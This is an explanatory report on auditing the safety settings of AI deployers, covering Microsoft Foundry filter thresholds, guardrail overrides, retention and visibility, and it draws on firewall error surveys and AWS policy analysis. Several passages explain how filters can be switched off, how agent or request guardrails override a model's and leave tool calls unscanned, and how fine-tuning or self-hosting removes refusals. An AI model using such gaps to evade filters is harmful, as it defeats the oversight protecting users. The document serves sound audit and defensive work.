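# Auditing the safety settings of thousands of AI deployers

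## What deployers can change and who can see it

A company that builds a product on an AI model usually controls part of what keeps the product safe. It writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which kinds of content a filter blocks, connects the model to documents and tools, and sometimes retrains it on its own examples. When thousands of companies make these choices separately, auditors have to find out what each one chose, judge which choices allow serious harm, and notice when an acceptable choice becomes a bad one. Security teams have long done similar work on firewalls and, more recently, on cloud accounts.

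### The chain from provider to user

A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a model and offers it to others. A hosting platform is a cloud service or app store through which businesses access the model. Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock, for example, both offer models from several providers. The deployer is the business or person that configures the model and offers the result to users (EU law uses the word more narrowly). Some deployers skip the platform and buy access from the provider. Others download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the provider has published, and run it on machines they control without the provider's further involvement.

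A deployer's safety configuration consists of the settings that affect what its product will refuse, filter or do. Many of these settings belong to guardrails, which are controls outside or on top of the model that block, flag or steer inputs, outputs or tool use.

The most flexible setting is the system prompt, text that the deployer sends to the model along with the user's messages. It has no fixed list of options, so a deployer can use it to keep a homework helper to mathematics or to have a companion app play any role the user asks for. Filters are much more rigid because the platform defines the categories and the deployer picks a threshold for each. Deployers can also block particular words or topics. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, they can attach blocklists to inputs, outputs or both, and add a ready-made list of profanities.

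Tools let a model act, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's record. The deployer decides which tools the model may call and whether any guardrail examines the calls. Microsoft's Foundry can scan what an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but only if the deployer adds controls at those two points. Knowledge files are documents from which the product retrieves passages to add to the prompt. They can contain dangerous material or instructions that a third party has planted for the model to obey, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions is off by default.

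Fine-tuning is the deepest change a deployer can make because it alters the model itself. The deployer supplies pairs of prompts and desired answers, and further training on them can weaken refusals that the provider trained in. Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned models but logs only whether each one is deployable, so a later auditor can't see the scores.

### Microsoft's content filters

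Microsoft publishes detailed rules on how its filter settings work. Classifiers in Foundry look for four categories of harmful content: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. They grade each prompt and each completion (the model's answer) as safe, low, medium or high in severity. For the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, the default threshold is Medium for all four categories, on both prompts and completions.

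| Filter setting | What the filter blocks | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Any customer |
| Medium (default) | Medium and high severity | Any customer |
| High | High severity only | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing; the service reports the severity it detected | Approved customers |
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers |

A customer can set each category separately and can use different settings for prompts and completions. Turning a filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft accepts requests only from customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible program. According to Microsoft's instructions for the older Foundry portal, nobody can currently become a managed customer. An ordinary deployer can loosen all four harm filters to High without approval, but cannot turn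 them off.

The rule does not cover every case. Any customer may switch off the prompt shield, a separate classifier that looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. For models that customers rent through "serverless" endpoints in the older portal, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a toggle that disables filtering and mentions no approval. Customers also get no filtering if they call such a model through a different programming interface. As of December 2025, Foundry supplied no built-in filter for Anthropic's Claude models at deployment, and Microsoft told customers to configure their own.

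An auditor can easily misread the scale. A threshold of Low blocks the most because it catches everything from low severity upward. But in its guide to severity levels, Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which contradicts the behaviour described in the same table. In its instructions for creating guardrails, Microsoft also advises deployers who want to start strict to begin with higher thresholds. Someone who follows that advice for a children's product gets the loosest filter available without approval.

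Microsoft publishes a template that defines a filter as code, including the category, the threshold, whether the control blocks or only reports, and whether it applies to prompts or completions. A program can compare thousands of these files, but the settings in a file may not be the ones in force. A deployer can name a different guardrail in a request's header, which overrides the deployment's guardrail for that call. An agent's guardrail, if it has one, fully replaces the underlying model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection set to High, while the agent has it set to Low and has no controls on its tools. Foundry then scans the user's message and the final answer at Low and does not scan the tool traffic for violence. An auditor who read only the model's settings would report the wrong threshold and miss the unscanned tools.

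### When a loose setting is a dangerous one

A configuration is permissive if it lets through content that a stricter available setting would stop. It is dangerously permissive if it allows serious harm that the deployment's purpose and users do not justify. Divergence means only that one deployment's configuration differs from another's, or from the default. Drift is a change over time in a deployment's settings or behaviour that nobody approved as a change in safety. A platform or parent company can rule out some configurations in advance with a minimum setting, the least strict value it accepts, but whether a configuration is dangerously permissive depends mostly on what the product is for.

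A hypothetical medical service supports patients in crisis. Microsoft grades suicidal wishes and personal experiences of suicide as medium severity, so the filter would block a patient's message about them at the default threshold. The service can move the self-harm threshold to High for prompts and keep it at Medium for answers, which lets it receive these messages while still filtering the model's replies.

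A security firm that assesses threats against its clients has the same trouble with the violence filter, because Microsoft rates even neutral references to terrorist groups as medium severity. If the firm also studies jailbreaks, it may need the prompt shield off to submit examples. Its riskiest feature may be a tool that writes attack code, but none of the four harm categories covers hacking or malware, so an auditor can't learn anything about that tool from the filter thresholds.

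Suppose the maker of a children's toy leaves every filter at the default setting, Medium, which lets low-severity content through. Microsoft's example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Low-severity self-harm content includes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. The model may still decline to produce such content, and a careful system prompt would help. This toy may be the most dangerous of these products, even though it uses only default filter settings.

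The same threshold can also give unequal protection across languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for these categories on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a Medium setting may catch less in a Swahili product than in an English one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 5,000 deployments, or 1 percent, are dangerously permissive. Suppose also that 1,000 deployers have changed a filter threshold, and that 40 of the 50 dangerous deployments are among theirs. An auditor who treats every change as a fault would open 1,000 cases, 960 of them for deployments that are not dangerous, and would miss the 10 dangerous deployments whose owners, like the toy maker, never changed a threshold.

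### Who can see what

Finding those 50 depends on access, because different parties hold the evidence on settings, conversations and behaviour. Behaviour means what the finished product does in use, after the deployer's code has acted on the model's answer. Anyone who can use a product can test its behaviour with probe prompts, which are requests that show whether the product complies with a rule.

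| Observer | Settings | Conversations | Behaviour of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider selling directly | Account settings and stored files; system prompts that arrive with requests | Yes, usually for a limited time | Only by testing it |
| The same provider under zero data retention | Account settings and stored files | Automated checks on requests; content kept only in exceptional cases | Only by testing it |
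| Provider behind another company's platform | Usually none | Usually none, though Claude on Foundry is an exception | Only by testing it |
| Hosting platform | The filters and thresholds that it stores | Often a flagged sample; less for customers with an exemption | Only by testing it |
| Outside auditor | What the deployer or platform discloses | What the deployer or platform discloses | By testing, if it can get access |
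| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | What the law lets it demand | By testing, if it can get access |
| Any outsider, for a self-hosted open-weight model | What the deployer discloses or the law compels | What the deployer discloses or the law compels | By testing, if it can get access |

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after it has processed a request. By default, OpenAI logs them for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those who enable it become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Deployers normally send system prompts as part of their requests, so the provider doesn't keep those either.

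Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and vector stores (the indexes that a product searches for relevant passages) until the customer deletes them. It also logs administrative changes, such as new API keys and altered organisation settings. Reviewers of a zero-retention customer could therefore use its knowledge files and part of its configuration history, but they would not have the system prompt that tells the model what to do with those files.

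The missing conversations matter because some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic gives that reason for requiring retention with its most capable models. Under its *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps conversations with the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days unless it expressly authorises otherwise, and it may keep flagged conversations from any model for up to two years. OpenAI has tried to detect misuse across requests while keeping zero retention. It acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its earlier checks judged each interaction alone. The document previewed Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI now offers. This system runs automated checks across related interactions while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the content. Such an alert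 could direct an auditor to a deployer, but it would not identify the setting that allowed the harm.

Different companies can monitor deployers on the same hosting platform, depending on who operates the model each deployer chose. OpenAI cannot see the prompts and answers that pass through its models on Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft looks for signs of abuse itself and may select a sample for review, first by AI and then by its own staff if necessary. Approved customers can opt out of data storage and human review, though Microsoft acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. Anthropic runs Claude on the same platform and can review content that its safety systems flag, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

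These arrangements change within months, so any account of who can see what needs a date. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's platform had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, no longer shares this content with any provider. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, but retains nothing from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Some customers have an exemption for the newer models, but it ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS will then hold their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

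An outside auditor starts with none of this access and depends on the deployer for most of it. With read access to a deployer's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an auditor could learn a good deal, because Azure stores each guardrail as an object that software can query. The account also shows whether Microsoft has stopped storing conversations for abuse monitoring. A property called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false" when storage is off and is absent otherwise. A regulator may be able to compel disclosure, but not of conversations that were never stored.

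Microsoft Foundry's managed compute option is halfway to self-hosting. It places a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines and leaves the infrastructure to the customer. Full self-hosting gives outsiders the least to examine, because a deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware need not send anything to a provider or platform. The deployer can remove every guardrail and fine-tune away the model's refusals without filling in a form. Without the deployer's cooperation or a legal order, an outsider can only observe how the product behaves, and only if they know it exists.

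## What firewall studies found about locally written rules

Firewalls control the traffic that passes between networks, most often between a company's internal network and the internet. A firewall's rule set is an ordered list in which each rule describes some traffic, usually by source, destination and service (such as web browsing or email), and either allows or blocks it. The firewall checks each packet, or small unit of data, against the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it applies a default action. The manufacturer can't write this list because it doesn't know which of a customer's machines are public web servers and which hold the payroll. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), the US standards agency's guidance, therefore covers how to establish a policy as well as how to configure, test and manage the firewall.

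AI deployers choose their own settings for much the same reason. Researchers have counted mistakes in firewall rules since the early 2000s, and their results suggest what an audit of deployers might find and where its counts could mislead.

### Two surveys from an outside auditor's position

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets for FireWall-1, a product of the security company Check Point. The rule sets dated from 2000 and 2001 and came from banks, telecoms firms, carmakers, universities and others. The average rule set had 144 rules and the largest had 2,671. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, knew of no earlier published count of firewall errors.

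Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, or even which machines were desktops and which were servers. He therefore counted only violations of well-established industry guidelines as errors, as an external auditor would. His list of 12 errors included allowing Windows file-sharing services across the firewall, letting more than five machines manage it, and allowing "any" service into the internal network.

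Nine of the 12 errors each appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80 percent of the firewalls had inbound rules that allowed any service, and a similar share accepted insecure connections to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just one error.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls. Eight of the original errors applied only to Check Point, so he drew up a new list of 36 that applied to both vendors. Over 60 percent of the firewalls had rules that allowed any service to any destination. In 42 percent, outside traffic could reach Microsoft file-sharing services, which worms such as Blaster had used to spread. Because the list of errors changed, the two surveys can't show whether firewalls got better or worse in between.

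The new list also covered services that are dangerous only on some machines. Companies need to let outsiders reach their web servers, but many printers, phone switches and routers have web interfaces too. Wool couldn't tell which machines were web servers, so he counted an error when web traffic could reach more than 256 addresses, reasoning that hardly any network has that many web servers.

A threshold like this can still be wrong for a particular organisation. The most common error, found in over 80 percent of firewalls, was letting more than 256 addresses send email directly to the internet. Wool's *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), the technical report behind the survey, concedes in a footnote that this setting may suit small companies and is a significant error only in larger ones that run their own mail servers.

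Auditors still use tests that don't require any knowledge of the organisation's business. For example, under the US Defense Department's requirements, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025), an auditor checks that the default policy for traffic between zones is "Deny".

### Complexity and errors

Wool also tested whether complicated rule sets contain more errors. For this he needed a measure that worked for both vendors. A Check Point firewall has one list of rules for all its interfaces (the points where networks connect to it), while a Cisco PIX has a separate list for each. Wool imagined converting a Check Point firewall by copying its list onto every interface, which led to this formula:

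complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

Objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to. For a Cisco firewall, the complexity is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. Wool then fitted a line to the results from all 84 firewalls:

errors ≈ 8 log10(complexity) − 10

A Check Point firewall with 150 rules, four interfaces and 400 objects has a complexity of 150 × 4 + 400 = 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the formula predicts 8 × 3 − 10 = 14 of the 36 errors. Each tenfold increase in complexity adds eight predicted errors, so the prediction at a complexity of 10,000 is 22.

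Individual firewalls varied widely around that line. Wool plotted lines one standard deviation above and below the fit, which at a complexity of 1,000 are at about 21 and 8 errors. An auditor could use complexity to decide which firewalls to inspect first, but would still have to inspect them to learn how many errors each one had. Even in the 2004 survey, which used an earlier measure of complexity, two of the simplest rule sets had six or more errors.

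Wool concluded that administrators can't manage complex rule sets effectively. That may be true, but a longer rule set also has more chances to contain each type of error, even if its author takes the same care over every rule. He recommended giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. By his formula, ten firewalls that each have a complexity of 1,000 would have 14 errors each, or 140 in total, while a single firewall with a complexity of 10,000 would have 22. Each part of the network might be safer, but an auditor would have far more findings to follow up.

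In *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity*, Chen, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed measuring complexity differently, by counting the conflicts between rules or judging how modular the rule set is. They planned user studies to test whether policies that are more complex by these measures are harder for people to understand.

### What safer defaults changed

Check Point made its defaults safer in version 4.1 of FireWall-1, while many customers were still running older rule sets. It turned off three very broad rules that had been on by default, two for the internet's domain name system and one for network diagnostic messages. Version 4.1 also had a setup wizard that added two protective rules. An administrator who accepted the defaults and used the wizard would avoid five of the 12 errors in the 2004 survey.

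The average number of errors fell only from 9.63 in older versions of the firewall software to 7.17 in version 4.1 and later. According to Wool, the improvements probably reached only customers who installed a new firewall or wrote a new policy from scratch. When a customer upgraded an existing rule set, the software converted the old rules and kept their insecure effects. The evidence for this comparison is limited, since only eight of the 37 rule sets came from the older versions.

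In the 2010 survey, newer software made no significant difference to the number of errors for either vendor. Wool attributes this to the kinds of errors he counted. Most of those in 2004 depended on global options that Check Point could ship with safer values. All 36 in 2010 depended on rules that administrators wrote themselves, and neither company had changed how those rules worked.

If AI platforms handle changes to defaults in the same way, a stricter default filter will protect new deployments but leave older ones unchanged. It won't fix a careless system prompt, which the deployer writes. An auditor would need to know when each deployer created its configuration and what the default was on that date, because two products on the same platform today may have started from different settings.

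### Rules that cancel other rules

Wool compared rule sets with an outside list, but an auditor can also look for rules that conflict with each other. In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) defined the ways rules can conflict within one firewall and called them anomalies. In the examples below, the guest room's network is part of the office network.

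| Anomaly | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Allow the office to reach the file server | Block the guest room from the file server | The block never applies |
| Generalisation | Block the guest room from the file server | Allow the office to reach the file server | The block works as an exception, often on purpose |
| Correlation | Block the guest room from all servers | Allow the office to reach the mail server | The order decides whether guests can reach the mail server |
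| Redundancy | Allow the office to reach the file server | Allow the guest room to reach the file server | The later rule adds nothing |

They also defined irrelevance, in which a rule describes traffic that never passes through the firewall. They treated shadowing as a critical error, but generalisation and correlation only as warnings.

Shadowing is most dangerous when the earlier rule allows traffic that the later one is meant to block. No service stops working, so no one complains, and a reviewer who skims the list sees the blocking rule without noticing that it has no effect. The reverse error is found sooner because someone complains that a service doesn't work.

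To see how often people make these mistakes, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy. With a single firewall and about 40 rules, experts had anomalies in about 8 percent of their rules, intermediate administrators in 13 percent and beginners in 27 percent. With three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures rose to 18, 26 and 39 percent. The group was small, and many of the anomalies were redundant rules, which waste effort but don't let unwanted traffic through.

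These checks find contradictions, not bad intentions or bad judgement. A rule set with one rule that allows everything has no anomalies at all.

Ordinary logs are a poor way to find shadowed rules, because a rule that never acts leaves no entry. Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker (2026), in *Wall-PROV*, addressed this by checking which other rules would also have matched each packet in a firewall's log. They tried the method on one firewall with deliberately faulty rules and found all the conflicts. The method misses a conflict if no logged packet matches the rules involved.

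Overrides on Microsoft Foundry can make a strict filter on a model as useless as a shadowed rule, because a guardrail set on an agent or a request replaces the model's. An auditor therefore has to work out which guardrail applies to each kind of request before judging the thresholds.

### How far to trust the numbers

Wool acknowledges that 84 rule sets are a very small sample of the world's hundreds of thousands of firewalls. A bigger problem is that they came from organisations that wanted an audit and were willing to pay for one, and some of these reportedly felt that their rules had become too complex to manage. He accepts that this may have biased the sample toward complex and badly configured firewalls. The finding that almost 80 percent of those 37 firewalls allowed any service inbound therefore can't serve as an estimate for firewalls in general.

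Wool also had a commercial interest in the findings. He co-founded AlgoSec, the company whose software analysed the rule sets, and was its chief technology officer. Nondisclosure agreements covered the data in the 2010 survey, so his counts are hard for others to check. But he published definitions of all 36 errors, so other researchers could check other firewalls for them.

The totals are a poor measure of danger because Wool gave every error the same weight, to avoid deciding how many medium risks equal one high risk. Letting any service in from the internet adds one point, and so does letting staff use outside instant messaging. Ten rules with the same fault count as one error, on the argument that an attacker needs only one way in. An auditor who used such totals to rank AI deployers could rank a product with five trivial faults as worse than one with a single fault that endangers children.

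Wool inferred the risk from the rules without trying to break in. In 2004 he wrote that unsophisticated attackers could have penetrated all but one of the firewalls. However, a rule that admits traffic does harm only if the traffic can reach something vulnerable. As indirect support, he pointed to the spread of worms that a well-configured firewall could have stopped. Their spread shows that many networks were open to those worms, but not how many.

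Later work broadly supports these findings and has some of the same weaknesses. Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues (2016), in *Case Studies of SCADA Firewall Configurations and the Implications for Best Practices*, examined the firewalls of seven industrial control networks, the kind that run power stations and water systems. They found violations of best practice in all seven, although they had expected good rules because the networks were fairly simple and the equipment was critical. In one network, a rule let every service that uses TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, into the control zone from another part of the network.

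The most useful result for auditors is that implicit rules, which come from other settings and don't appear in the written list, let insecure protocols into the control zone in all seven networks. In most of those networks, the written rules kept such protocols out. Ranathunga and colleagues also qualify Wool's advice to keep firewalls small, since even simple networks had faulty ones. But the configurations averaged 764 lines, about twice the median for the Cisco firewalls in Wool's survey.

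The largest recent figures come from another seller of audit tools, the firewall management software company FireMon. It announced in July 2025 that 60 percent of enterprise firewalls failed high-severity compliance checks on first evaluation. According to Carrier Management (2025), the data came from new FireMon customers, so the sample has the same bias as Wool's. Security MEA's *FireMon Reveals 58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* reports a later analysis based on 9.2 million policy checks. A sample that large removes most of the chance error but not the bias from who chose to become a customer.

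More than 60 percent of the rules in FireMon's data had no owner or no documentation, and 30 percent were completely inactive, according to SC Media UK's *Many Enterprise Firewalls Fail Critical Compliance Checks*. Without a record of why a rule exists, an auditor can't easily tell a justified exception from a forgotten one. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a crisis service that had loosened its self-harm filter without recording why.

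### From exact rules to system prompts

An auditor of AI deployers can take Wool's approach and check for a short list of settings that hardly any product could justify. This would give a rough baseline across thousands of deployers, much as automated checks do for cloud accounts. It would also produce the same kinds of errors as Wool's list, such as flagging a security firm that studies jailbreaks and passing a toy maker that kept the default filters.

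The correlation between complexity and errors is less certain to hold for AI products. A product with many tools, knowledge files and overlapping guardrails gives its maker more to get wrong, so it seems sensible to audit such products first. But the numbers in Wool's formula come from 84 firewalls and can't be used to predict how many faults an AI product will have.

Firewalls have the further advantage that their rules have an exact meaning. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (Diekmann, Hupel and Carle, 2016) describes mathematically how the Linux firewall iptables filters packets, and gives a computer-checked proof that a rule set can produce only one outcome for a given packet. Software can therefore analyse the rules without sending any traffic, and its results can hold for every possible packet. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) contrasts this with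 testing, which can't achieve full coverage.

Software can misread rules even when they are exact. Diekmann and colleagues ran an existing analysis tool on the firewall of a small storage device. The rules treated the local network differently from the rest of the internet, but the tool reported that they treated every address alike. One reason was that the tool could not interpret a rule limiting how often certain packets could arrive.

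Unlike a firewall rule, a system prompt has no exact meaning that an auditor can work out from its text. "Do not give medical advice" doesn't define which questions count as medical, and the model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The prompt's effect can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the deployer doesn't edit the prompt. Auditors could find some prompts that invite harm by reading thousands of them, but they couldn't establish this way that the rest prevent harm.

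Other guardrails fall in between. A blocklist that matches exact words is close to a firewall rule. A filter threshold sets exactly which severity grades are blocked, but a classifier assigns the grades and can get them wrong. Guardrails also differ in their default action. A firewall can block everything that no rule allows, and a deployer can similarly limit an agent to a short list of tools, but a content filter normally lets through whatever its classifier doesn't recognise as harmful.

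Diekmann and colleagues found a way to analyse rules that contain conditions their software can't interpret. They mark each such condition as unknown and produce two simplified rule sets, one at least as permissive as the original and one at least as strict. If the permissive version blocks a packet, the real firewall must block it too.

An auditor could treat a system prompt as an unknown condition of this kind. If none of a customer-service agent's tools can issue refunds, directly or indirectly, the agent can't issue one, whatever a user types. The auditor can establish that from the settings alone. If the agent has such a tool and only a sentence in the system prompt forbids its use, the auditor should assume that refunds are possible and test how often the model follows the instruction.

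## How cloud posture management works and how well

A company that rents storage and computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google has to configure its own part of the service, including who can read each file, which machines the internet can reach and how staff log in. Large companies have too many of these settings to review by hand, and staff change them every day. Posture management uses software to continuously compare many systems' settings with a list of required settings. It suits the cloud because the platforms store the settings and let software read them.

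### Following one storage bucket through the loop

AWS stores customers' files in containers called buckets. Suppose a hospital employee creates a bucket called northside-forms so that patients can download blank registration forms, and gives it a policy that lets anyone on the internet read every file in it.

The hospital's monitoring software first has to find the bucket. It requests a list of the buckets in each AWS account that the hospital has connected. If the employee had opened a separate account and paid by credit card, the bucket would not be on the list, and none of the later steps would happen.

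Next the software reads the settings. Whether the public can read a bucket depends on its policy, its access control list (an older type of permission), and Block Public Access, which overrides the other two. Here the employee has turned Block Public Access off, so the policy takes effect.

The software then compares the settings with a benchmark, the list of required settings. Benchmarks commonly require that no bucket allow public reading, and northside-forms fails this check. Some checks have no clear result. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) built a tool called ScubaGear to check Microsoft 365, the office software that many federal agencies use. According to CISA's *BOD 25-01* implementation guidance, the tool marks failed requirements red and failed recommendations yellow. It marks a setting grey if it can't evaluate that setting through Microsoft's interface,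 and someone then has to check by hand.

The failed check on the bucket becomes a finding, a recorded mismatch that someone must fix or excuse. A finding without an owner will probably go unresolved. AWS automated the work of assigning findings for accounts that belong to its own staff. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how AWS's tools open a ticket for each violation, assign it to the resource's owner and close it once the owner has fixed the policy, without any action by the security engineers.

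If the hospital has hundreds of findings, it has to rank them. A public bucket of patient records is an emergency, but it can have the same policy as a harmless public bucket of blank forms. The software needs data on what the buckets contain to rank them properly. In 2026, CISA issued a directive that ranks a different kind of work, software updates, by risk, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

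The employee explains that the forms are meant to be public, and the security team excuses the finding. In ScubaGear, an agency handles such cases by listing the requirements to omit in a configuration file, with its reasons and an optional end date. CISA warns that omissions can create blind spots.

The software then scans again at regular intervals or when something changes. AWS Config, for example, runs a new check whenever a customer creates a resource or edits its policy. Six months later, a new receptionist saves completed registration forms to northside-forms. No setting has changed, so a change-based check doesn't run, and the excuse keeps the old finding out of the regular reports. If the excuse had an end date, someone would at least have to look at the bucket again.

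### Declared settings and live settings

Many companies define their buckets in a template that lists the resources they want and the settings each should have, and a tool such as AWS CloudFormation creates them. An auditor can use software to compare each setting in the template with its current value on the platform and list the differences. A difference often means that someone changed the live system directly, perhaps during an emergency, and never updated the template. Reapplying the template would reverse that change, which could close a security hole or bring back the problem the change was meant to fix.

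A live setting can match its template and still be unsafe. If the template makes a bucket public, the live bucket will match it but fail the benchmark, so an auditor has to check live settings against both the template and the benchmark.

Templates also leave out many settings, which the platform sets to its defaults. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access by default on every new bucket, including those created through CloudFormation. It did not change existing buckets, according to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022). A company that used the same template in January and June of that year could therefore have two buckets with identical declarations but different live settings. Software that checked only the settings listed in the template would report no difference.

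### Detecting, preventing and repairing a bad setting

A scan detects a bad setting after it has taken effect. Detection is the easiest approach to introduce because reading a setting can't break anything, but the bucket stays public until somebody fixes it. If the hospital scans every night and the owner takes a week to fix the setting, strangers could read the files for up to eight days.

Prevention stops the setting from taking effect. AWS customers can use IAM Access Analyzer to check who would have access to a bucket before they deploy a change to its permissions. Block Public Access is cruder, since it stops public access whatever the reason. People with a good reason for public access have to turn the block off for their buckets, and they may have to rewrite scripts and templates written for buckets without it, as Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for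 all new buckets* points out.

Automatic repair changes the live setting without waiting for the owner. It closes the gap fastest, but it can stop a working product. If software had made northside-forms private on the first day, patients would have lost access to the registration forms.

One way to limit the damage is to tell the software which requests it must not block. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a method that starts with a policy, a limit on how permissive it may be and a set of requests it must still allow, then tightens the policy step by step until it meets the limit. Someone has to write that set, and the repair may block a legitimate request they forgot. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues at AWS, presents another method that generates a more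 restrictive policy from an existing one. They developed it because policies are hard to keep up to date as an application's needs change.

### Comparing two access policies exactly

The simplest software decides whether a policy is too permissive by searching its text for suspicious patterns, such as an asterisk where the name of a permitted user should be. An asterisk means "anyone", but a condition elsewhere in the policy may limit what it allows. Backes and colleagues give an example of two message-queue policies that both contain the asterisk, though only the second lets anyone send messages. The first requires messages to come from a particular source. The second has the same condition but applies it only if the request includes a source, so anyone can get around it by leaving the source out.

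Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, an AWS tool that works from what a policy means instead of what its text looks like. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny access. It grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches and no "deny" statement does. Unlike firewall rules, the statements have no order. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants. To find out whether policy A is more permissive than policy B in any respect, it looks for a request that satisfies

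A and not B

which means a request that A allows and B forbids. A program called an SMT solver does the searching. It can prove that no such request exists without trying every possible request, much as algebra can prove that an equation has no solution.

This is a smaller version of an example from the same paper. A university course has a folder with three files, and three kinds of people might ask to read them, which makes nine possible requests. Policy A lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy B lets everyone read every file, except that students can't read the answers.

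| Who asks | Exam | Answers | Class roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Both policies allow it | Neither allows it | Only B allows it |
| Teaching assistant | Both policies allow it | Both policies allow it | Only B allows it |
| Stranger | Only B allows it | Only B allows it | Only B allows it |

No request satisfies "A and not B", so A is at most as permissive as B. Five requests satisfy "B and not A", and three of them come from strangers. Policy B was meant to keep the answers from students, but it published them to everyone else, so a student could probably get them by not logging in.

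An organisation can use the same comparison to enforce a rule across thousands of policies. It writes one boundary policy that allows everything acceptable, for instance reading files only from the university's own network, and checks that no live policy allows a request that the boundary policy doesn't. Zelkova classifies the first policy as less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other forbids. It returns "unknown" if it can't interpret part of a policy or runs out of time. When Backes and colleagues tested it on a million randomly selected questions, it answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds.

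The logic is exact, but someone has to define what it should look for. AWS, for example, needed a definition of "public" that didn't require asking each customer whom they trust. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), a policy counts as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. Wool had to choose a similar cut-off for his firewall survey. Zelkova can prove that a policy exceeds the threshold, but not that the threshold is right for a given customer.

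The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that its formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of policy. That would be true for northside-forms, where a search for asterisks would find the problem. Exact reasoning is more useful for the message queue, because a text search would either flag both policies or pass both, and an auditor with thousands of policies can't read each one to find out which is dangerous.

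### Counting what a policy allows

Zelkova can show that one policy is more permissive than another but not by how much. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) proposed counting the requests each policy allows. In the university example, A allows three requests and B allows eight. To compare two policies, an auditor counts the requests that only the first allows and those that only the second allows, here zero and five. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two counts to measure relative permissiveness.

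Real policies cover file names that don't exist yet, so Eiers and colleagues count every name up to a maximum length. One example simplifies the policy behind a data breach at Capital One. An attacker gained control of an AWS role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and a misconfigured policy gave that role broad access to the bank's buckets. With names of up to 20 characters, a policy covering every bucket lets the role read about 2.50 × 10³⁶ more names than a policy limited to a single bucket. The single-bucket policy allows about 1.05 × 10²⁰ more than one limited to two files.

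Almost none of those names belong to real files. The count would be the same whether the bucket the role needed held ten server logs or ten million customer records. Auditors who know which files exist can add a list of them as a constraint, so that the tool counts only requests for real files.

A more serious weakness appears in another of their examples. In December 2021, AWS expanded a policy that its customer support systems use and accidentally gave them permission to read the contents of customers' files. A bot published the change, several users raised concerns, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that each version allowed, for names of up to 100 characters:

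| Version of the policy | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| Expanded, with the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

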